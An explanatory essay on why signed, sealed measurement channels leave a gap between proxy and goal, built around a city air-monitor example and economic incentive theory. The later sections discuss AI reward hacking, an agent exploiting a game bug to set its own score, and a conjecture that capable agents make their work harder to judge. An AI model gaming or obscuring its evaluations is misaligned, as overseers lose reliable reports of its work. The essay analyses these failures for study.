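# Why a tamper-proof measuring channel does not close the gap between proxy and goal

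## Goal, measurement and what authentication guarantees

People often cannot directly observe the result they want, so they measure something close to it and reward whoever improves the measurement. Governments fund schools based on test scores, and AI developers train systems on numerical scores that stand in for good work. But the measurement can improve while the result does not, a problem usually called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart.

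An obvious remedy is to protect the measurement by sealing the instrument, having it sign its data cryptographically, and checking every record on arrival. This works against forged readings. But a genuine reading can still be misleading, and to determine how much these protections help with that, we need to distinguish a few quantities.

### A city and its air monitor

Suppose a central government wants clean air across a city. It cannot measure the air everywhere, so it installs one monitor in a sealed casing. Every hour the monitor signs a score from 0 to 100, with higher scores for cleaner air, and sends it to the capital. The central government pays the city government a bonus that grows with the score.

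The central government is the principal, a term from economics for the party that wants something done and pays someone else to do it. Its goal, written G, is clean air across the city. The monitor responds only to the air at its inlet, which is the measured state, M. The bonus depends on the report, R, which is the score that reaches the capital. The channel connects M to R and consists of the sensor, the software that turns its signal into a number, and the transmission line. The city government is the optimizer, meaning the person, organisation or AI system whose choices are rewarded according to the report. The score is a proxy, a measurable quantity that the principal uses in place of the goal.

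The three quantities form a chain:

G → M → R

The air across the city affects the air at the inlet, which affects the score. Say that all three stand at 50 and the city government would like the report to be 70. It can shut down coal boilers across the city, which lifts G to 70 and carries M and R up with it. It can steal the monitor's key and send a 70 while the air at the inlet stays at 50. That is channel tampering: changing R without changing M. Or it can ban traffic on the two streets around the monitor. The air at the inlet then really does stand at 70, the score is correctly 70, and the rest of the city goes on breathing air at 50, or slightly worse if the traffic has moved there. Such a move is an upstream intervention, a change to M by a route that does not pass through G. (The inlet is inside the city, so G does move by a hair. Nothing turns on this.)

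For now, the inlet counts as the boundary between the sensor and the air, though this is debatable in some cases, such as when somebody puts a tent over the whole station.

### What a signature, a seal and a timestamp establish

In computer security, authentication is proof that a report came from the named device and was not altered. If someone also checks freshness, it is proof that the report came at the stated time. Signatures, seals and timestamps each provide part of this proof.

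A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The monitor holds a private key, which is a secret number, and the central government holds the matching public key, which anyone may know. Before sending a score, the monitor's software condenses the message into a short digest with a hash function and combines the digest with the private key to make the signature. The government computes the digest again from the message it received and uses the public key to check it against the signature. If anyone changed a 50 to a 70 on the way, the check fails, and nobody without the private key can make a new signature that passes. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) sets out this procedure for federal agencies in its *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023). NIST's *Digital Signatures*, an overview page, states the guarantee as follows: the claimed signatory signed the information,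 and nobody modified it afterwards.

That guarantee begins when the monitor signs a number, so a number that was already wrong still passes the check. The guarantee also depends on the private key staying secret, and NIST warns that following the standard does not make a particular implementation or the larger system around it secure.

As an article in American Scientist (2006) explains, a seal on a device is meant to leave evidence that somebody got in and, unlike a lock, is not seriously meant to keep anyone out. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) put metal seals on nuclear material and on their own surveillance cameras. According to the IAEA's *Small device big effect*, an inspector who finds such a seal untampered knows that whatever it encloses is still intact. For the city, an unbroken seal is evidence that nobody has opened the casing since the last inspection,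 but it doesn't show what the air outside is like.

A time-stamping service supports proof only that a piece of data "existed before a particular time" (Adams, 2001, *Time-Stamp Protocol (TSP)*). So the city cannot invent a reading in October and pass it off as one that existed in June. It could still hold back a clean reading from Sunday and submit it as Monday's, because Sunday's record did exist before Monday. Writing the signing time into the message does not solve this, because, as NIST (2009) pointed out, that time gives no assurance to anyone who cannot trust the clock behind it. One remedy in the same document is for the verifier to supply data that goes into the signed message. If the government sends the monitor an unpredictable number each hour and the monitor signs that number together with the score, the signature cannot be older than the number. NIST (2025) has since withdrawn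 the document, but the reasoning does not depend on its status.

If all these checks succeed, the government knows that this monitor, with its casing unopened, produced this score within this hour, and that nobody has altered it since. All of that is true in the city with the two closed streets. The checks pass there, as they should, because the record contains nothing false. But the government has not learned how the air at the inlet compares with the air in the rest of the city. That is a relation between M and G, and signatures, seals and timestamps apply only to later steps in the chain.

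### Integrity, accuracy and validity

A report can fail in integrity, accuracy or validity. These are easy to confuse, but any one can fail while the other two hold. A report has integrity if nobody has interfered with the channel, and it is accurate if it matches the measured state. Its validity is the degree to which the measured state represents the goal.

Integrity can fail on its own. This happens if a city official uses the stolen key to send an invented score of 50 in place of the monitor's, when the inlet air is typical of the city and its correct score that hour happens to be 50. If the official had sent 70, accuracy would have failed too.

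An authenticated reading can still be inaccurate. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018), which sorts the ways in which metrics fail under pressure, includes the example of a wind gauge that may read systematically low above the wind speed it was designed for. This can happen even if nobody has tampered with the gauge and it stands in the right place. Signing the reading would authenticate it but leave the error uncorrected.

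In the city with the closed streets, only validity fails, because R matches M but M no longer tracks G. Validity can also fail when nobody is scheming, if the engineers happened to put the monitor in a park.

The distinction between integrity and accuracy also matters for the word "authentication", which arms control specialists use for both. *Authentication in Arms Control* (Tolk, 2015) defines it both as confidence that the monitoring hardware and software report accurately on the items and conditions at a facility, and as assurance that the data came from the specified equipment, in the designated time window, without later alteration. A US working group used the broader meaning. *Authentication Procedures* (Kouzes, Bratcher and colleagues, 2001) defines authentication as the process by which the inspecting side becomes suitably confident that a system's output reflects the true state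 of the monitored item. It adds that the IAEA applies the word to the data and uses "vulnerability assessment" for checks on the equipment.

Arms controllers have good reason to ask for more than a signature. The country under inspection has a strong motive to cheat and may have the detector to itself for a while. Under New START, the US–Russian treaty on nuclear warheads that was then in force, inspectors who brought their own equipment had to send it 30 days ahead, the host could partly dismantle it in an eight-hour examination with the inspector present, and it stayed in a host-controlled facility between uses. Vavrek, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems*, who describe these rules, propose a test for what may have happened inside the box. Before handing the detector over, the inspector places a radioactive source in front of it,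 runs it through a secret sequence of random settings (voltage, gain, measuring time) and stores the energy spectra that come out. When the detector returns, the inspector runs the same sequence again. Radioactive decay is random, so the two sets of spectra never match exactly. The inspector therefore squares the difference between the two counts in each energy channel, divides by the variance that counting noise alone would produce, and averages over the channels:

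(1/J) Σⱼ (pⱼ − p′ⱼ)² / (pⱼ + p′ⱼ)

Here pⱼ and p′ⱼ are the counts in channel j before and after, and J is the number of channels. A value near 1 means noise accounts for the difference, and a value far above 1 triggers an alarm. The method detected two kinds of tampering in a demonstration with a sodium iodide detector.

This test compares a detector with its own earlier state, so a detector that had been wrong from the first day would pass. The test therefore checks integrity but not accuracy. To check accuracy, Kouzes and colleagues have the inspectors measure reference sources whose properties they already know. After both checks, the inspectors can be fairly sure that the reading is right about the object in front of the detector. They have still learned nothing about objects that the host keeps in another building, which is the same limit the central government faces with its monitor.

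No real device is tamper-proof. Kouzes and colleagues expect confidence in a device to approach 100% without ever reaching it, while cost and time grow faster than confidence does. But suppose the government has a tamper-proof channel, in which only the measured state M and ordinary sensor noise ε affect the report R. Then R = M + ε, where the city cannot influence ε. This generous assumption guarantees the government integrity, and accuracy up to the noise, but leaves only validity open.

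### Just enough about causal graphs

In a causal graph, each quantity is a node, and an arrow from one node to another means that the first directly affects the second. A directed path is a route that follows the arrows forwards. An intervention sets a node from outside, overriding whatever normally determines it, and its effects spread only along directed paths leading away from that node.

The city's graph needs one more node than the chain had. Let L be the traffic on the streets next to the monitor:

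G → M → R, and L → M

A directed path runs from L through M to R, but L has a negligible effect on G. A ban on traffic beside the monitor therefore raises the score and leaves the city's air about the same. An analyst with ten years of records from before the bonus might never suspect this. If L hardly varied in those years, G and R rose and fell together, and the score looked like an excellent guide to the air. The correlation was real, and it lasted until someone had a reason to change L.

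Manheim and Garrabrant use graphs like these to distinguish several ways of breaking the link between a goal and a metric. In what they call metric manipulation, someone sets the metric directly, as when a teacher alters grades or the city forges R. In an intermediary intervention, someone sets a node between the goal and the metric, which makes the two independent. A hose blowing filtered air into the inlet would do this, because M would then be the same whatever the rest of the city was breathing. The traffic ban matches another of their cases, in which an agent finds and changes a cause of the metric that was constant or unobserved when the regulator chose the metric. A tamper-proof channel removes every arrow into R that the city could use except the one from M, but it leaves the arrows into M in place.

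### Goodhart's law and its four variants

Writing about monetary policy in 1975, Goodhart said that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The version most people know is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) credits this wording to Keith Hoskin and its popularity to Marilyn Strathern, and notes that attempts to express the law mathematically are only a few years old.

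How bad the collapse gets depends on how the errors are distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses one of the simplest possible models, in which the metric equals the goal plus a discrepancy. If the discrepancy follows a normal distribution, very large errors are extremely rare and Goodhart's law holds only in a very weak form. If the discrepancy follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, huge errors are more common than hugely good outcomes. The correlation between metric and goal then turns negative among the highest scores, so a higher score there tends to mean a worse result on the goal.

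The four usual variants come from Garrabrant, and Manheim and Garrabrant define them more formally. Authentication bears on them very unequally.

- Regressional: whoever selects the highest scores also selects lucky errors, so the goal tends to fall short of what the score suggests.
- Extremal: pressure on the proxy pushes the world into unusual conditions, where the old relation between proxy and goal no longer holds.
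- Causal: the principal acts on the proxy, or on something connected to it, in a way that changes or bypasses its link to the goal.
- Adversarial: an agent whose aims differ from the principal's makes the proxy fail.

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) illustrates the first and third with everyday examples. In the regressional case, a coach who drafts basketball players on height alone will get fairly good players and still be disappointed. In the causal case, a person carries an umbrella to make it rain.

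The variants overlap. The traffic ban is adversarial because the city wants the bonus while the central government wants clean air, but it works through a causal mechanism. Demski and Garrabrant also suggest that as optimization gets stronger, failures appear in roughly this order: regressional, causal, extremal, adversarial. A proxy that has worked well under weak optimization may therefore still fail in the ways that matter most.

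## The argument, premise by premise

The argument that a tamper-proof channel leaves a gap between proxy and goal has four premises. In the terms already set out for the city and its monitor, they are:

1. The principal rewards or selects the optimizer according to the report, R.
2. Authentication removes every path from the optimizer's actions to R that bypasses the measured state, M.
3. M has causes other than the goal, G, and the optimizer can reach some of them.
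4. Some of those causes raise R more cheaply than G does.

If all four hold, the optimizer will put effort into the cheaper causes, and the score will improve by more than the air does.

Each premise can fail. The conclusion is also easy to confuse with the stronger claim that securing a channel "only moves the pressure". The premises imply that a city with a sealed monitor will spend effort on the streets around it, but not that sealing the monitor caused this, since the city may have been cleaning those streets all along.

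### Whether the optimizer answers to the report

A bonus that grows with the score makes the first premise true, and so does promotion based on the score. A ministry that promotes the mayors with the best scores will end up with mayors whose cities score well, whether or not any of them has thought about the monitor.

But the premise is a matter of degree. City officials breathe the air too and may want it clean for its own sake. The principal may also look at more than the score. *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)* (Gibbons, 2001) gives examples from business. Citicorp could value its currency traders' positions every evening, but it based part of their bonus on the opinions of the bank's salespeople about how they had handled clients' orders. Lincoln Electric is famous for paying by the piece, but about half of a worker's pay was a bonus based on a supervisor's judgement.

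The principal can also drop the bonus. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, consider a homeowner who hires a builder. She can measure whether he finishes on time but not whether he is careful or helpful, and a job done without any care is worth nothing to her. Any bonus for punctuality leads him to put all his attention into punctuality, so the best contract (among those linear in the measure) is a flat fee. This result depends on Holmstrom and Milgrom's assumption that the builder is willing to do some work without a bonus. A flat payment to the city would likewise remove its financial motive to clean beside the monitor, and any motive the bonus had given it to clean elsewhere.

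### Which routes stay open

An idealised tamper-proof channel satisfies the second premise by definition. Real devices only approximate such a channel, and how much the premise covers depends on where the channel ends, which is a separate problem.

Where the premise holds, it is valuable to the principal. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) analyses incentives with causal influence diagrams, which are causal graphs like the one for the city, with extra nodes for an agent's decisions and for the reward it maximizes. However capable an agent becomes, it can have a reason to influence a quantity for the sake of reward only if that quantity lies on a directed path from one of its decisions to the reward. So if sealing cuts every path around M, a cleverer city government gains nothing by looking for one.

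The reverse inference fails. A path from the traffic on two streets to the score shows that the city could raise the score by changing that traffic, but the graph leaves out how strong the effect is and what the city would give up to get it. Everitt and colleagues say that a diagram can establish that an incentive is absent, but never that it is present. They also distinguish tampering with the reward process from what they call gaming, in which the agent leaves the process alone and collects reward that the designer did not intend. The traffic ban is gaming, whereas their design principles deal with tampering.

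The third premise is true when the sensor responds to something the optimizer can change separately from the goal. Wind also changes the air at the inlet, but the city cannot control the wind. Gibbons retells two cases from industry. Division managers at the food company H.J. Heinz earned a bonus only if earnings rose from the previous year, so they shifted the timing of shipments and paid for services in advance, at some cost to the firm. Sears paid its car mechanics according to the profit on repairs that customers authorised, and the mechanics talked customers into repairs they did not need. The shipments and repairs were real, so even tamper-proof accounts would have recorded them.

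Sometimes the premise is close to false. Gibbons cites economist Edward Lazear's study of a car windshield company that switched from paying its fitters salaries to paying them per windshield. Output rose, partly because people worked harder and partly because the scheme attracted and kept workers who did well under it. The number of windshields fitted is very nearly what the firm wants. Gibbons adds that few jobs are so narrow or so easy to monitor.

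The last consideration is cost. If closing the two streets meant compensating hundreds of shopkeepers, shutting a coal boiler across town might cost less per point of score, and the city would shut the boiler. The city compares what the next point would cost by each route. If that cost rises the more a route is used, the city will use several routes at once, stopping on each where the next point costs the same. How the city divides its effort, and how sealing the measuring channel changes that division, then depends on the particular costs.

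### A city with three kinds of effort

Let x be effort that the city spends on cleaning the whole city, y effort on cleaning beside the monitor, and z effort on altering data. Measure R and G as improvements on today's levels, and suppose

R = x + 2y + 4z

G = x + 0.1y

cost = ½(x² + y² + z²)

A unit of effort beside the monitor raises the score twice as much as a unit spent on the whole city, but improves the city's air only a tenth as much. A unit of forgery raises the score four times as much and does not improve the air. The squared terms make each further unit of an effort harder than the last, but doing more of one effort does not make another harder.

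Suppose the government pays 1 for each point of R. The city expands each kind of effort until the next unit would cost as much as it earns, which gives x = 1, y = 2 and z = 4. The score R rises by 21 and air quality G by 1.2. If the government then seals the channel, z must be 0. The costs and payments for the other two kinds of effort have not changed, so the city still chooses x = 1 and y = 2. The increase in R falls to 5, and the increase in G stays at 1.2.

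In this version, the seal doesn't shift any spending to the monitor's streets, where the city spends 2 with or without it. The air gets no cleaner, but the seal is still useful because the city stops wasting 8 on forgery and the government pays 5 in bonuses instead of 21.

The result is different with a quota. Suppose the city has to reach R = 5 and gets nothing for going further. Before sealing, the cheapest way to get there is x = 0.24, y = 0.48 and z = 0.95, and the air improves by only 0.29. After sealing, the city has to make up the difference with real changes to the air somewhere. The cheapest mix is then x = 1 and y = 2, which raises G to 1.2. Effort beside the monitor roughly quadruples, so there is displacement, but cleaning across the city quadruples too. The city's costs rise from 0.60 to 2.5, and it may prefer to miss the quota if the penalty is smaller than that. Quotas also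 have a weakness that Gibbons points out in step-shaped contracts generally, which is that the agent has no reason to do any more once it has cleared the hurdle.

A third version of the example supports the pessimistic slogan best. The city has ten hours, each hour produces one unit of any effort, and no effort gets harder with repetition. At first the city puts all ten hours into forgery, which gives a score of 40 and no improvement in the air. When the government seals the channel, the city moves all ten hours to the monitor's streets, which gives a score of 20 and G = 1. Putting the ten hours into the whole city would have given G = 10, but a score of only 10.

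Most real cases presumably fall between fully separate costs and a single pool of hours. An intermediate case keeps the payment of 1 per point but adds ¼(xy + xz + yz) to the cost, so that the efforts compete mildly for the same staff. Before sealing, forgery takes so much of the staff's attention that the city does no general cleaning. After sealing, the freed attention goes partly to the monitor's streets and partly to general cleaning.

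| What the city faces | x, y, z before sealing | x, y after sealing | G before | G after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per point, separate costs | 1, 2, 4 | 1, 2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Quota of R = 5, separate costs | 0.24, 0.48, 0.95 | 1, 2 | 0.29 | 1.2 |
| Ten hours, constant returns | 0, 0, 10 | 0, 10 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 per point, efforts compete | 0, 1.07, 3.73 | 0.53, 1.87 | 0.11 | 0.72 |

Holmstrom and Milgrom give the general condition behind the two rows with payment per point. An agent chooses the level of each effort at which its marginal cost equals its reward per unit. Whether changing the reward for one effort affects another depends on the cross-partial derivatives of the cost function, which measure how doing more of one thing changes the marginal cost of doing another. For the agent, sealing the channel is like cutting the reward for forgery to zero. This leaves the other efforts unchanged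 if the cross-partials are zero. If forgery and street-cleaning are substitutes, meaning that more of one raises the marginal cost of the other, the agent responds by putting more effort into street-cleaning.

Forgery and effort beside the monitor could also be complements, a case missing from the slogan. Officials who have studied the monitor closely enough to forge its data may also know which hours and streets affect its readings most. If we subtract ¼yz from the original cost to represent this, then under the payment of 1 per point, sealing cuts effort beside the monitor from 3.2 to 2.

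So the claim that securing a channel only moves the pressure elsewhere holds when a roughly fixed amount of effort goes to whatever is best rewarded. The claim is false when each point earns a reward and the cost of one activity doesn't depend on how much of another is done. Under a quota, it omits the more beneficial part of the effect. Evidence is needed to tell which case a real city resembles, and China's experience after it secured its pollution monitors provides some.

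### The angle between pay and purpose

The three-effort city is a small example of multitask agency theory. In older economic models of incentives, an agent chose only how hard to work, and the principal weighed the benefit of stronger incentives against the risk they put on the agent. Holmstrom and Milgrom gave the agent several tasks, so pay also affects how the agent divides attention among them. Their main example is a teacher who is paid for test scores and may neglect students' curiosity and writing skills to drill what the test covers. The harder it is to measure the neglected tasks, the weaker the incentive should be on the measured one. Prendergast (1999) derives the prediction that jobs with a lot of room to shift effort this way will have no pay for performance.

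One of their results bears directly on secured channels. Take the teacher again, with a measured task (1) and an unmeasured one (2), and suppose the measure is free of all error. If the teacher does some of both, the best bonus per unit of the measured task is

α₁ = B₁ − B₂ · C₁₂/C₂₂

B₁ and B₂ are the values to the principal of one more unit of each task. C₁₂/C₂₂, which comes from the cost function, is the amount of unmeasured effort that the teacher drops for each extra unit of measured effort. The best bonus is therefore the value of an extra unit of measured effort minus the value of the unmeasured effort it displaces. If that loss is large enough, the best bonus is zero, even when the measured task is useful and perfectly measured.

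Their model also allows for measures that respond to things the principal does not want, such as manipulating accounts. If manipulation wastes resources, the principal should set the bonus by weighing that waste against the genuine work the bonus brings in. This suggests that sealing the channel makes a higher bonus worth paying, because it prevents forgery. The payment of 1 per point hid this benefit.

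To put a size on this benefit, list the effects of one unit of each effort on the goal and on the report as two vectors:

f = (1, 0.1, 0) for G

g = (1, 2, 4) for R

If the two point the same way, paying for R buys G. If they are at right angles, paying for R buys no G at all. The cosine of the angle between them measures the alignment:

cos θ = (f · g) / (|f| |g|)

Here f · g is the sum of the products of matching entries, and |f| is the length of f. The cosine is 0.26 before sealing. Sealing deletes the last entry of each vector, leaving (1, 0.1) and (1, 2), and the cosine rises to 0.53. The angle narrows from about 75 degrees to about 58.

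The economic meaning comes out in a few lines, which follow the derivation in Gibbons. Say the government pays b per point. The city then chooses efforts equal to b times the entries of g. Count one unit of G as worth 1, and call its value minus the cost of effort the surplus (the bonus itself cancels out, because one side pays what the other receives). The surplus is b(f · g) − ½b²|g|², and it is largest at

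b = (f · g)/|g|² = (|f|/|g|) cos θ

*Formal Measures in Informal Management* (Gibbons and Kaplan, 2015) uses the same formula. Before sealing, the best rate is 1.2/21, or about 0.06 per point, and the surplus is 0.034. After sealing, the best rate is 0.24 and the surplus is 0.144. If the government could observe G and reward it directly, the surplus would be 0.505. *Performance measure congruity in linear agency models with interactive tasks* (Budde, 2006) shows that the attainable share of this maximum is exactly the square of the cosine. Sealing therefore raises the city's share from about 7% to about 29%.

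This changes the conclusion about payment per point. At a fixed rate of 1, sealing did nothing for the air. But that rate is far too high for so poor a measure, and counting the city's costs, the surplus was negative both before and after sealing. If the government sets the best rate in each case, sealing raises G from 0.07 to 0.29, about a fourfold improvement in the air. No effort moves from one route to another in this city, so the gain comes entirely from the higher rate that sealing makes worthwhile.

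Suppose instead that the government fixes validity but not security. It finds a measure that responds to real cleaning exactly as the goal does, but forgery is as easy as before, so R = x + 0.1y + 4z. The best attainable surplus is then 0.030, slightly lower than the original 0.034, because forgery now dominates the report even more. With these numbers, a better measure doesn't help until the channel is secure, but then it raises the surplus from 0.144 to 0.505. This case is an objection to concluding from the four premises that security is a distraction.

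A proxy can correlate closely with the goal even when the cosine is low. *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker 2002) describes performance measures by two parameters, distortion and risk, neither of which is correlation with the goal. As Gibbons explains in discussing Baker's model, a division's earnings and its parent company's share price may rise and fall together because the business cycle drives both. Paying on earnings would still encourage the division to ignore the long run. Weather creates a similar correlation in the city example, because it changes the air at the inlet and the air everywhere else together.

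All these figures assume that the efforts are equally hard and do not interact. Budde shows that the relevant angle is generally the one between the efforts the pay induces and the efforts the principal would have chosen, and that this angle depends on how hard each effort is. If cleaning beside the sealed monitor were ten times as hard, with R and G unchanged, the attainable share would rise from 29% to 74%. Noise causes further trouble when the agent dislikes risk. Schnedler (2006), in *Task Difficulty, Performance Measure Characteristics and the Trade-Off*, compares measures with the same signal-to-noise ratio and proves that a perfectly aligned one is sure to be best only if all tasks are equally difficult and have no spill-overs. So the cosine, which is exact for the invented city, is a rough guide to a real one.

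### Is distortion inevitable?

Economists have usually stated the result with a qualification that leaves room for exceptions. Baker (1992), in *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement*, showed that contracts based on something other than the principal's objective will not, in general, give the best possible incentives, even when the agent does not mind risk.

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, make a stronger claim about AI. Reward hacking is the habit of AI systems of scoring well by exploiting gaps in how developers evaluate them. Wang and Huang argue that it is no correctable bug, because any optimized AI agent will under-invest in the aspects of quality that its evaluation does not cover. They derive this from four axioms, meant to be ones no alignment researcher could deny:

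- Quality has several dimensions, N of them.
- The evaluation compresses them into a smaller number, K.
- The agent's effort responds to the evaluation.
- The agent has limited resources.

A fifth axiom, about tools, comes in later.

In their model each dimension i of quality has a true weight wᵢ, and the principal wants the weighted sum W to be as large as possible. A number λ between 0 and 1 describes how far the evaluation drives the agent, as opposed to values that it has taken over from the principal. The agent then behaves as if its weights were

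λrᵢ + (1 − λ)wᵢ on each dimension that the evaluation covers

(1 − λ)wᵢ on each dimension that it does not cover

where rᵢ is the reward that the evaluation attaches to dimension i. The proof compares these with the true weights. On an uncovered dimension the ratio of the agent's weight to the true one is 1 − λ, and on every covered dimension it is higher. The two sets of weights are therefore not proportional, and with a fixed budget and diminishing returns, different proportions lead to different allocations of effort. The uncovered dimensions get less than they should, and W falls short of its maximum.

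This is valid given the weights, but the weights do not follow from the axioms. The axiom on evaluation does not restrict the form of the compression, so it permits an evaluation that outputs a single number equal to W. Then K = 1, which is less than N, as the axiom requires. An agent that maximizes this number maximizes W, and there is no distortion. In the sealed city, a score of R = x + 0.1y would be such an evaluation. The city would put in x = 1 and y = 0.1, and the surplus would reach the full 0.505. The inevitability of distortion comes from the further assumption that an evaluation rewards some dimensions one by one and gives the others no weight.

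Wang and Huang discuss a similar objection, that a single model could judge an AI system's whole performance at once. They reply that one score controls behaviour along only one direction in the space of qualities and leaves the others uncontrolled. That is true, but when W is linear, a move at right angles to w, the vector of true weights, leaves W unchanged. If the score points along w, the principal therefore loses nothing in the uncontrolled directions. As with the city, the angle between the score and w matters, rather than the number of dimensions the evaluation outputs.

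Distortion is still common, because nobody knows how to build a score equal to W for any complex task, and a score chosen by ordinary means will almost never match W exactly. Baker's wording holds, but "inevitable" is too strong. Wang and Huang accept that, even in their own model, distortion shrinks when effort on a covered dimension also improves an uncovered one, as when careful reasoning makes an answer both more accurate and more coherent.

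Another way to close the gap is to choose an agent with suitable preferences. In Chaigneau's *Misaligned Agents* (2026), firms do best by hiring managers whose own preferences lean towards whatever the firm measures badly. The firm can then pay strongly for what it measures well and leave the rest to the manager's inclinations. Wang and Huang rule this out by assuming that the agent's own preferences match the principal's weights. Without that assumption, λ could be ½ and the agent could care twice as much as the principal about the uncovered dimensions. If the rewards on the covered dimensions then equal their true weights, the agent's total weights match the principal's on every dimension. It is unclear whether developers could produce an AI system with such an exact bias.

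An index that developers could estimate before they release a system seems to be the paper's most useful tool in practice. It is the ratio of the agent's weight on a dimension to the true weight. Wang and Huang state that, when effort is equally productive on every dimension, the agent over-invests in a covered dimension exactly when its index is above 1. Under a fixed budget this is wrong, because over-investment also depends on the indices of the other dimensions. For example, if three equally valuable dimensions have indices of 1.1, 3 and 0.5, and quality grows with the square root of effort, the ideal is a third of the effort on each. But the agent puts only about 12% into the dimension with an index of 1.1, because it spends most of the budget on the one at 3.

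The fifth axiom concerns agents that use tools. Each tool adds at least one dimension of quality, and so does each pair of tools that interact, so dimensions grow roughly with the square of the number of tools, while developers' spending on evaluation usually grows more slowly. If every pair interacts, ten tools bring 55 dimensions and a hundred bring 5,050. An evaluation that covers five dimensions per tool would go from 91% coverage to 10%. Wang and Huang conclude that hacking gets worse without limit. But coverage counts all dimensions equally, whatever their importance, and their main proposition shows that a loss exists but not that it grows as coverage falls. They propose testing the prediction by giving the same model more tools and checking whether its work gets worse on dimensions that nobody scores.

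Wang and Huang end with a conjecture about very capable agents, which they say they have not proved. An agent below some threshold of capability takes the evaluation as given and shifts effort towards what the evaluation covers. Above the threshold, the agent also puts effort into making its work harder to judge, without touching the evaluator's code. A sealed channel would not prevent this, and improving the evaluation might not help for long if the agent can degrade it faster.

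## Where the channel ends and the measured world begins

Authentication blocks only those ways of changing the report that bypass the measured state, which so far we have taken to be the air at the monitor's inlet. But people can still act at the inlet or just outside it, and some of what they do there looks much like tampering.

### From the data link outwards

Forged data is the easy case because it counts as channel tampering wherever we draw the boundary between the channel and the measured world. A perfect signature with a key nobody can steal would expose it.

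In software, the forgery can happen before anything is signed. Everitt and colleagues mention a bug in some versions of Super Mario that lets a player run arbitrary code through particular sequences of moves. A capable AI agent could perhaps use it to set its own score. A signature added afterwards would be valid, because the game did output that score.

Now suppose the official stuffs gauze into the monitor's inlet. The gauze holds back dust, and the monitor accurately measures the cleaner air behind it. A perfect signature would correctly certify that this monitor produced this score from the air that reached its sensor. The seal on the casing would also be intact, because the gauze goes in through the opening the monitor needs to sample air.

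If M is the air just outside the inlet, the gauze is channel tampering because it changed the score but not that air. If M is the air at the sensing element, the gauze changed M and counts as an upstream intervention. Both descriptions fit the facts, but the first is more practical because the inlet tube is part of the instrument and a technician can test it. If she releases dust of a known concentration in front of the inlet, the score will be too high, and she will know something is wrong with the monitor.

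A thermometer can work correctly even with a heat source next to it. Polymarket, a website where people bet on real events, settled its bets on the daily high in Paris using a single thermometer at Charles de Gaulle airport, which belongs to Météo-France, the national weather service. On the evening of 6 April 2026, the reading jumped by about 4°C. On 15 April, it reached 18.8°C in the late afternoon, began to fall, and then rose from 16.9°C to 21.9°C in 12 minutes, according to station data in Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026). The contracts for those two days attracted about $1.4 million in bets, and each drew more than double the usual volume. One account bet $735 that 6 April would reach 21°C and won nearly $14,000, according to DL News' *Polymarket bettors bag big win betting on the weather*. Météo-France cited "physical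 findings" on one of its instruments and filed a complaint with the airport police alleging tampering with an automated data processing system.

The popular explanation is that someone used a hairdryer, which Mealha's *Hair dryer trick behind €25,000 win?* describes as an unverified online rumour. Clubic's *L’arnaque la plus improbable de 2026* (2026) reports that the station stood beside a public road, behind a fence one metre high, with no camera on it. Using a hairdryer there would have been easy enough. Police had arrested nobody when Clubic reported on the case in late April.

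If a hairdryer caused the reading, a perfect signature would have certified that this thermometer read 21.9°C at that minute, and the air around it really was about that warm. Heating that air is an upstream intervention in the terms used for the city, although Météo-France's complaint calls it tampering. A calibration test the next morning might find nothing, because the hairdryer, unlike gauze left on a sensor, would be gone.

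The evidence against the readings came from outside the temperature channel. Ruben Hallali, a meteorologist whose firm certifies weather data for insurance policies, pointed out that no neighbouring station showed the jump and that humidity at the airport station fell abruptly during the second one. Heating a pocket of air would cause such a fall. When air warms from 16.9°C to 21.9°C without gaining moisture, its relative humidity drops by about a quarter, for example from 60% to 44%. A warm, dry wind would have the same effect, but the neighbouring stations should have registered it.

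Whether the reading was wrong also depends on who was using it. If a Polymarket contract is a bet on the highest temperature this station records, the winners were right, and there was no gap between report and goal for anyone to exploit. Polymarket let the payouts stand, Mealha reports. But pilots use the same reading for take-offs and landings, and 21.9°C was false for them because they need to know the temperature of the air over the runway.

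A signed photograph can mislead in much the same way. Some cameras sign each image as they take it, and an insurer might accept only signed photographs of damage. A claimant with an undamaged car could use such a camera to photograph a screen showing a dented one. Even a perfect signature would certify only that this camera recorded this pattern of light at this time. The insurer could then require cameras that also measure depth and sign the result. A flat screen would fail that check, so the claimant would need a dented door from a scrapyard. As the checks got stricter, the fake scene would have to be more like the real one, until the claimant found it simplest to dent the car with a hammer. The photograph would then show a real dent in the right car, but the insurer still wouldn't know whether there had been an accident.

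### A real price that misled the lender

A market price is even harder to separate from the world it measures, because it consists of trades. Mango Markets was a lending and trading platform that ran automatically on a blockchain. Such platforms get outside facts, such as prices, from a feed called an oracle. In October 2022 Avraham Eisenberg withdrew about $110 million from the platform. According to DL News' *Prosecutors appeal acquittal of Mango Markets exploiter Avraham Eisenberg*, he traded with himself to push up the price of the platform's own token, MNGO, and then borrowed against contracts whose value depended on that price.

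Suppose a trader holds ten million tokens priced at 10 cents, worth $1 million. The token is so thinly traded that $2 million of purchases drives the price to $1. A lending program that lends half the value of any collateral now values his original holding at $10 million, so he borrows $5 million against it. He stops buying, the price drops back, and he forfeits the collateral instead of repaying the loan. He has given up the $1 million holding and the $2 million he spent on purchases, and received $5 million, for a profit of $2 million.

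A perfect signature on the price feed would have certified only that the token had traded at that price, which it had. The people whose money Mango lent out needed to know what the collateral would sell for once the buying stopped.

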